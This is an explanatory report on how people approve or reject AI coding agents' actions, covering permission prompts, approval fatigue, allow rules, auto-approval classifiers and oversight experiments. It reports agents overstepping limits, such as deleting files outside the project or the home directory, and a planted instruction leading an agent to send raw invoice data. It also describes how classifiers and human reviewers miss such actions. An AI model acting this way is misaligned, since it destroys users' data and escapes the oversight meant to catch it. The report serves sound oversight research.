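# How time pressure and repeated approvals affect human judgment of AI-generated plans

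## What a person is asked to decide when an AI proposes a plan

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. These actions may include reading files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Software developers usually run coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on their own computers with their own privileges, so the agent can delete whatever the developer could delete. The common protection is to make the agent stop and ask for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 ask the user to approve or reject individual operations while the agent works.

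That protection depends on the person who answers. People tend to decide worse when they have only seconds, and also, for partly different reasons, when they have already said yes to the same sort of question many times that day. Some vendors, aware of this, now pass most of the questions to a second model, as Claude Code has done by default on several of its plans since August 2026, but many decisions still reach a person.

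### A cleanup job, from plan to command

Suppose a developer has an old project that has grown untidy and tells a coding agent to clean it up. The agent looks through the project's folder and proposes five steps:

1. Find the folders that hold leftovers from earlier builds.
2. Delete those folders.
3. Remove software packages that the project no longer uses.
4. Correct the settings files that still mention those packages.
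5. Run the test suite to check that everything still works.

The developer accepts the plan, and the agent starts work, asking again before it runs each command. Most of these requests are routine, but at step 2 the agent asks to run `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ../shared/`, which would permanently delete all three folders and everything in them. The `build/` and `tmp/` folders are leftovers, as described. The `../` in the third path means "one level up", so `shared/` is outside the project, and two of the developer's other projects depend on it.

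The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a user who asked Claude Code in December 2025 to clean up packages in an old code repository. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The `~/` stands for the user's home directory, and Willison (2025) noted that the command deleted most of the user's Mac. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which Codex had unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly when it was running with full access and no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can reach). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% of those with a known scope involved files outside the project folder.

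### What the reviewer sees

The developer in the example decides at two points. Plan approval is a single decision to accept, reject or change the list of steps an AI proposes before it starts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how this works in Claude Code. The agent can read files and explore while it writes the plan, and the program normally blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent run with automatic checks, approve it and review each edit by hand, or ask the agent to keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

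At this stage, the reviewer sees a description of what the agent intends to do, in ordinary language. "Delete those folders" is a sensible step, but the agent has not yet written the command, so there is no `../shared/` path to notice yet. A developer who approves the plan with automatic checks, perhaps just to get things moving, also decides not to see most of the commands. The second model would then check the deletion in step 2. By default, it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, though Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee safety.

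Under per-action approval, an agent working on a task must ask the user to allow or deny each action, or each action of a listed kind, through a separate permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows an example with the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). The prompt contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic checking; or no. Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, a stored instruction that lets all later actions matching a pattern run without a prompt, including in future sessions in the same repository.

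Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those three also reduce the number of later questions. Refusing takes a little more effort. If the user says no and types a reason, the agent continues with that information, but a bare no usually stops its work. The difference between pressing one key and typing a sentence matters to someone in a hurry.

The deletion prompt at least shows the evidence, ten characters at the end of a line beneath a description such as "Remove leftover build folders". For other commands, the prompt shows less evidence. `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes the contents of whichever folder the variable `DIR` names, but if `DIR` is empty, it deletes from the root of the whole filesystem, and the user can't tell from the text which will happen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.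 They also reproduce a Codex prompt for a trivial job, replacing one word in a file outside the project. The user had to approve a dense one-line shell script, and the prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place.

### What the reviewer would need to know

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, break the reviewer's problem into what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional approval prompt covers only part of the second of these. In their example, an agent has to reconcile a company's invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user allows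 the tool, knows the recipient and sees an unremarkable file name, but sending the file would still be a breach because it contains the raw rows copied several steps earlier.

The cleanup command raises a similar question about how `shared` got onto the list, and a second question that can't be answered from any log, which is whether anything still uses `../shared/`. That depends on the developer's other work, so the developer probably knows the answer but has to stop and remember it. Wang and colleagues point out that judging even "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" takes an understanding of the project and how its owner works. It also matters whether there is a backup. Zhong and colleagues found that in 40% of the reports where they could tell, the user never got everything back.

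More information seems to help people judge requests, but it also slows them down. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, with 20 people assigned to each of four screen designs. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the forbidden requests and took a median of 16 seconds. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. The groups were small and the decisions had no real consequences, but the extra 23 seconds per prompt matters for any attempt to improve prompts by adding detail.

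The developer also can't count on catching the mistake afterwards, because the usual last check is to read the agent's code changes, and those don't show that a folder outside the project was deleted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found only a loose connection between how carefully they reviewed code and how carefully they reviewed actions before approving them. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

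A reviewer can take a shortcut by relying on the agent's description instead of checking the action itself. If the plan looked sensible and a prompt is labelled "Remove leftover build folders", the reviewer may approve it based on the label alone. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It can occur without tiredness or repetition, even at the first prompt of the day.

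### Four outcomes

Any single decision has one of four results. The reviewer may reject a harmful proposal (harm caught) or approve it (harm missed), and may approve an acceptable proposal or reject it. Hossain and colleagues reported enough to fill in all four for the people who saw only the short description:

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 120 harmful requests | 54 (harm caught) | 66 (harm missed) |
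| 120 acceptable requests | 10 (false rejection) | 110 (acceptable proposal approved) |

The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects, here 54 of 120, or 45%. The miss rate is the other 55%. A false rejection is the rejection of an acceptable proposal, which happened here in 8% of cases. The catch rate and the false rejection rate should be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every harmful proposal but makes the agent useless. Both rates depend on how well the reviewer can tell harmful proposals from acceptable ones and, separately, on how ready the reviewer is to say no.

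Prevalence is the share of proposals put to the reviewer that are harmful. In this experiment it was one half, far higher than developers see in practice. Prevalence strongly affects how likely a rejection is to be correct. In the experiment, 54 of the 64 rejections were correct. If only 10 in 1,000 proposals were harmful and reviewers caught harmful proposals and refused acceptable ones at the same rates, they would catch four or five harmful proposals and wrongly refuse about 82 acceptable ones. Nearly every rejection would then be a mistake, and real reviewers would soon start approving proposals instead.

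Other experiments also include harmful actions more often than they occur in ordinary work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic's test was closer to working conditions, with one dangerous command per session in sessions that could run past fifty prompts. The studies also define harm slightly differently. Yan would count the deletion of `../shared/` as overreach because nobody asked for it. Hossain and colleagues would not, because they count breaches of a restriction the user has set, and the developer in the example never told the agent to stay inside the project.

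### Too little time and too many requests

A reviewer can face two pressures, separately or together. One is having little time for a decision, as when a developer has a meeting in two minutes and a single prompt is holding up the job. The other is having to make many similar decisions in a row, as when the same developer has a free afternoon and reaches the fortieth prompt. In practice, each pressure makes the other worse. If reading a prompt carefully takes 39 seconds, a hundred prompts take over an hour, and few people will spend that long on them.

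Approval fatigue is the everyday name for what happens when, in the words of Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The term describes a result that could have at least five causes. The first is haste, which means giving a request less time than it needs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a developer's complaint about having to click something every ten seconds. The second is habituation, in which repetition itself weakens a person's response to a prompt, whatever its wording. The third is overload, in which the requests contain more than the person can take in, however willing they are. Fourth, a reviewer may have learned to believe that requests are harmless because every one so far has been. The fifth is bodily tiredness, which would also impair the person's judgment of anything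 else at that hour.

The cause matters because a night's sleep would restore a tired reviewer but would not help one who has concluded from four hundred harmless prompts that prompts are harmless. That conclusion may even be right about most prompts, but approving the exception could do serious damage. Surveys cannot easily separate the causes. A third of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, which could reflect habituation, a learned belief that prompts are harmless, or growing (and possibly deserved) trust in the tool.

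### Why most of the evidence comes from elsewhere

Research on how people approve agents' actions is very new. Of the 59 academic papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, five dealt with approval during a task. Salerno and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, found no earlier study of how developers understand individual permission requests and decide on them. Computer security, medicine, patent examination and drug regulation have a much longer record of people approving or rejecting a stream of proposals, under time pressure or in large numbers.

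How far a finding from those fields applies here depends on whether the stakes are similar, harm is about as rare, and people find out when they have been wrong. Having more at stake does not necessarily lead people to review more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Rarity matters because people who almost never see a harmful request have little reason to keep looking for one.

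Feedback is the hardest to match, because a person who wrongly approves a command may see the damage at once or never. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 83% of the users whose awareness could be established noticed the damage immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% did not notice at all. People seldom report harm they have not noticed, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably larger. A developer who approves deleting `../shared/` and does not open the other two projects until spring will believe until then that the approval was harmless.

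## How coding-agent users moved from approving each action to automatic approval

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. By late November, a second model answered most of these approval requests by default in new sessions. Many users had already chosen some form of auto-approve, meaning any setting that lets actions run without a person deciding on each one. These settings differ considerably in how much they hide from the user.

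### What each setting hides

Developers see the most of an agent's work in what Claude Code now calls Manual mode. The agent reads files without asking but stops for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network. In the cleanup job, the developer would see `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ../shared/` before it ran. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents, however, and found that by default Codex, Cursor and OpenCode can write inside the project without asking.

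Claude Code's "accept edits" mode also approves file edits automatically, along with a few common file commands inside the project folder, including `rm`. For example, `rm -rf build/ tmp/` would run without a prompt. Adding `../shared/` to that command would bring the prompt back because the path is outside the project folder, and the prompt would be easier to notice with fewer others in the session. People who choose this mode usually plan to review the changes afterwards in a line-by-line list. That works for edits, but version control, the software that records a project's history, skips files the project tells it to ignore. These typically include leftover build folders, so the list wouldn't show that they had been deleted.

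Allow rules, which users can also write by hand in a settings file, can be narrow or broad. `Bash(npm test)` allows one exact command. `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`, and a Python program can delete, upload or overwrite any file the user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls such rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command. Users no longer approve commands that match a rule, including ones the agent had not proposed when they set it.

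The pattern in an allow rule matches the text of a command, which is a poor guide to what the command will do. In 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one cause was a filter that checked a command's wording rather than its effect. Permissions also stay in place after the job that prompted them is done. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. According to Anthropic, no allow rule in Claude Code now covers a recognised command to delete the whole disk or the user's home directory, which is what went wrong in the story Docker told.

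A sandbox can let commands run without a prompt, and without anyone judging them, as long as they stay inside its limits. If it covers only the project folder, the deletion of `../shared/` fails, and the agent may then ask to run the command again without the sandbox. Codex's sandbox is on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox suited the work poorly. It blocked test suites and builds that needed files elsewhere, the agent kept asking to run commands outside it, and some users got tired of this and switched it off. Even with the sandbox on, an agent can still delete the project's own files.

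Bypass mode turns off approval prompts. Claude Code users start it with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, and users of several agents call the practice "YOLO mode". Codex controls prompts and the sandbox separately. OpenAI explains that `--ask-for-approval never` stops the prompts but works with any sandbox setting, while `danger-full-access` gives the agent full access to the machine. With both protections off, the agent in the cleanup job deletes all three folders, and the developer's only notice is a line of output scrolling past.

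In the newest arrangement, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode first applies stored rules, except very broad ones such as `Bash(python*)`, which are suspended while the mode is on. The agent can then read files and edit inside the project without review. Nearly everything else, especially shell commands, goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor a hostile page could lead the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and the user gets a notification. The program asks the user for approval again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

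With Codex's Auto-review, the agent acts freely inside its sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether it may act outside and gives a reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the agent gains no access it could not already request. Users can miss the swap, however. In a forum post, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one customer had found that the reviewer accounted for more of the month's 12,092 turns than the models the customer had picked, and asked what it did.

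### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch. On 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans, beginning the following week. By late November, it had extended the default to every plan and cloud provider for people using Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code.

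Some Claude Code sessions still start in Manual mode, including those at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and those run by scripts with nobody present. Because no one can answer a prompt in a scripted session, Claude Code refuses any action that would need one unless the script's owner has approved it in advance. Administrators at other organisations can also turn auto mode off.

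Anthropic's advice changed over time. In March, the company reported that the classifier had let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. It treated a request like "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a destructive step the user had never mentioned. The developer's instruction in the cleanup job is just as vague. Anthropic told people who carefully approved every action that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them.

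By August Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had also changed the comparison and now set the classifier against the average user clicking through prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the testers did. Both pieces of advice can be right, but the August advice depends on how many users had stopped reviewing carefully, and Anthropic's own logs are the main source on that.

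### What the usage figures show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the first set of figures, which covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Anthropic published more figures when it announced auto mode and again when it changed the default.

| Date | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Sessions on full auto-approve, users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
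| Late 2025 to early 2026 | The same, users who had reached 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Turns that the user interrupted, users with around 10 sessions | 5% |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | The same, more experienced users | about 9% |
| March 2026 | Permission prompts approved | 93% |
| June 2026 | Active command-line users who had written a Bash allow rule | 49.5% |
| June 2026 | Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |
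| August 2026 | Permission prompts approved | 97% |

A turn here is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

The rise from 20% to over 40% may be only partly due to people growing more relaxed with practice. The data include only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start, and cautious people may have stopped using the tool before they got that far. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may be users setting the product up the way they had always wanted it.

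The two approval rates are harder to interpret, because Anthropic gives no sample or period for either. If they are comparable, refusals fell from 7 in 100 prompts to 3. Allow rules should have the opposite effect, since they remove the most routine requests and leave the more unusual ones for the user. Perhaps people paid less attention, or perhaps the agents proposed fewer bad commands. A high approval rate doesn't show which explanation is right, since OpenAI reported that its Auto-review agent, which can't get bored, approves around 99% of the requests it receives. The same Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions, which counts against a general readiness to say yes.

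The allow-rule figures are more troubling, if only because a rule stays in effect. Anthropic said that the share of users with a Bash rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It added that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for whole programming languages, but didn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written rules had in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half had. The 25% of sessions that began in bypass mode are also hard to interpret. Anthropic recommends that mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where a mistake can't reach the user's own files, and the figure doesn't show how many of the sessions ran in one.

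Users moved to automatic approval partly because agents take so many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which command to run, so approving each action meant checking work they had mostly handed over.

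Other vendors have published much less. OpenAI reported that Codex sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval, and that most of its own Codex Desktop use, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), now happens in that mode. Neither figure shows which settings OpenAI's customers choose.

### Earned trust or giving up

Anthropic's interpretation in February was that experienced users still supervised the agent, but in a different way. They let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so both auto-approval and interruptions rise with experience. This is a sensible way to oversee a competent assistant, and two independent studies support the interpretation. In the survey Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. In Salerno and colleagues'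 study, which combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when they needed to.

The rise in interruptions does not by itself show that users became more watchful. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt, while someone on auto-approve has to interrupt, so the count would rise even if both were equally watchful. Interruptions are also infrequent, since at around ten actions per turn, an interruption in 9% of turns is about one for every 110 actions.

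People interrupt coding agents mostly to steer them. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who glances at the screen now and then can correct a misunderstanding, which takes several minutes to play out, but a command like `rm -rf` can finish before anyone reads it.

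Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other precautions, and found no sign that they do. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of development work with unreviewed approval of seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of 110 comparisons linked autonomy to the use of safeguards. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both what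 they had heard and how they handled approvals.

These are self-reports from a sample that was never meant to represent all developers, and a correlation can't show why people behave as they do. Salerno and colleagues' interviews give some reasons, and they contain evidence for both interpretations. Some people had relaxed after watching an agent work reliably, and others relied on a controlled environment to limit the damage. But one interviewee, after many similar requests, said "I stopped caring", and another, with three hours to deliver, planned to read nothing and ship whatever passed a test. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a user may click out of fatigue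 or because of a deadline. An allow rule makes that mistake when a tired user picks "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt. People seem to want something else when asked in a calmer moment. Yan's volunteers chose "ask" for most of the standing rules they could set in advance, though they had no work of their own to finish.

Reports of real damage show that auto-approve can go badly, but not how much more often than manual approval does. Zhong and colleagues found auto-approval among the causes of 80 of their 290 reports, or 28%. Prompts that gave the user too little information to judge by were a cause in 31 reports, a few of which also involved auto-approval. Whether 28% is high depends on how many sessions ran on auto-approve across the 13 agent programs in the collection, which is unknown. The 28% falls within the range of Anthropic's figures for full auto-approve, and the collection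 mixes confirmed damage with flaws that had not yet harmed anyone.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing risky work on live systems may have been more likely to keep the approval prompts on, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

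Anthropic has a commercial interest in less manual approval. By its count, auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests, and longer unattended runs make its models more useful. Its interpretation of user behaviour also changed as the product did. In February, it took auto-approval combined with interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. In August, when it was replacing the approval prompts, it said a 97% approval rate suggested that "many users are clicking through reflexively". The two interpretations don't strictly conflict, since the first concerns people who no longer used the prompts and the second concerns those who still got them, but both favoured less manual approval.

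The figures are still useful. A count of the rules in people's settings files needs little interpretation, and two university-led surveys found, as Anthropic did, that many developers approve actions without reading them closely. The surveys can't confirm the scale, or how many of the approvals were careless. None of Anthropic's reports gives the time people took to answer a prompt, which would help distinguish quick, informed approvals from reflexive ones.

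## How often people stop a harmful action when asked to approve it

In three experiments with AI agents from the second half of 2026, researchers planted harmful requests and counted how many people refused them. People stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful actions, depending on the experiment and what the screen showed. Planting requests lets researchers measure mistakes, which they can't do from an approval rate of 97% when nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful.

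### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the largest of the three before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

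Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6, which means that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Adding a human check after the classifier would therefore have raised the total only from 89% to 89.6%, though someone who faced far fewer prompts might have read each one more carefully.

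Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the late group had 100 people, a result of 5% would fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest or gave the agent the biggest jobs, and they might have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. A better test would randomly set the number of harmless prompts that came first before each session began.

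Even at face value, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it, so a long run of prompts in that session can't explain most of the misses. Perhaps the testers brought a habit of clicking yes from their own work, or perhaps they never meant to read the prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 143 refusals are harder to interpret. Claude Code users in general refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the prompt contained, and the 5% refusal rate late in sessions would be barely above the rate for harmless prompts.

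The testers also had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and they could reasonably think that a machine built for a study was safe to wreck, so approving a deletion wasn't necessarily careless. A developer whose own files were at stake might look harder. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than they would be working alone.

The comparison with the classifier depends heavily on the phrase "clearly dangerous". Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, but a model that judges text can more easily catch a command whose danger is plain from its text. Harm can also sit inside a script that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing automatic approval systems on tasks built that way, and harm got through in 35% to 94% of the tasks. The text of the cleanup command also doesn't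 show whether anything still uses `../shared/`. The 89% is therefore weak evidence about cases like these, and people would probably do worse on them than 13.6%.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change the company wanted to make. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the main point, that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every attack in a test that hid malicious instructions in web pages and files.

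### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real work removes the doubts about paid testers but raises others. A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, with overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two percentages count harm with a severity of 7 or more, but manual approval did worse at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

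Users chose their own mode and may have kept riskier work under manual approval. Flagging could also bias the comparison, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flag each mode. If there were a million sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, the percentages would amount to 63 harmful manual sessions and 62 harmful auto mode sessions. A higher flagging rate for auto mode is plausible because its sessions tend to run longer without a pause, but the systems could instead flag manual sessions more often.

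It is also unclear how much of the harm in the manual sessions came from actions a person was asked to approve. Many users have allow rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of the gap may therefore come from the rules rather than from people's decisions when asked.

### A simulated day with an assistant

The second experiment provides much better evidence about human reviewers. In early August 2026, Yan paid 113 American residents outside the software industry $10 each for about 11 minutes. They supervised an imaginary assistant that sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. Every participant saw the same plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages".

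Thirty-four people approved or denied all 18 actions themselves. Another 44 had a model that let 8 necessary actions through and left the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, for them to decide. The remaining 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each.

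People who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. With the model's screening the figure was 53.9%. Under the users' own rules it was about 20 points lower than with a prompt for every action, and the uncertainty around that gap runs from 8 to 32 points. These are the shares who approved each action when a prompt reached them:

| Action nobody had asked for | Prompt for every action | Prompts screened by a model | Users' own rules |
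|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
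| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The airport call accounts for a good part of the misses. Most people would probably welcome it, and it's debatable whether approving it is a mistake. Without it, people blocked 68% of the overreach when they saw every action. Yan also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so someone who approved the insurance may have wanted it.

The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 (81%) were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to users, who approved 133 (67%) of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran under an automatic rule. Even for private data, where "never" would have stopped two harmful actions and no useful ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", which is understandable because they didn't know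 which actions would come up that day.

It is unclear why people with rules approved so much more at the prompt. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count, leaving more permissive people to answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even when the total includes the actions that "never" blocked, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, against 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful. Yan's data can't settle the question, but they do show that some people changed their minds. Before the task, participants said whether an assistant should ever do such things unasked. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" for an action later got a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

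Recruitment was not fully random, because Yan added participants to the rules group alone after the first wave. The gap was 25 points in the original random sample, so the extra recruits didn't create it. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

People who judged all 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, or just under 8 seconds per action. Those with the model's screening spent 120 seconds on 10 prompts, or 12 seconds per prompt, but their decisions were no better in this test. They still approved nearly half of the overreach, even though seven in ten of their prompts were for harmful actions and they knew the assistant was asking only about things it was unsure of.

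### Other tests of oversight

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has taken over the AI agent they are working with. Each of 303 participants did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate while a hidden note in one CV steered the agent's ranking. They then reported whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen a single notice at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and to 25% with a dialog that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. The dialog is the most similar to a permission prompt, since people had to acknowledge it before going on.

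The ranking of the three warnings is less certain than the low overall rate, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in one place but base the percentages on groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. IT professionals noticed slightly less often than other people in every group, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance.

People can also overlook visible harm. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), participants wrote a reply and compared it with an agent's reply that revealed more sensitive details. 48% preferred the agent's reply or thought both were equally good. If participants had sent the replies they preferred, the leak rate would have risen from 15.7% to between 38% and 55%, depending on how one counts the people who liked both. They may have judged how well the replies read rather than what they disclosed.

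In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. The arrangement more reliably affected how many bad actions people encountered than whether they corrected one they could see.

By contrast, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from supervision in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They had 22 people do eight online tasks by themselves and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator agent, on websites designed to manipulate them. Supervising helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. The study compared supervising with working unaided, so it doesn't show how often a supervisor catches an agent's mistakes.

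### Why one test found 14% and another 60%

Anthropic's and Yan's experiments differ in nearly everything, so no single cause can explain the 46-point gap. The third experiment, by Hossain and colleagues, lies between them and varied what the approval screen showed. Besides the short description and the full log, they tested a screen that added only the exact details to the description. Another screen combined the log's facts into one statement of what the action would do, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

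| What people saw | Harmful share | Catch rate | False rejections | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session, one swapped prompt | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Simulated day, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% | 8 |
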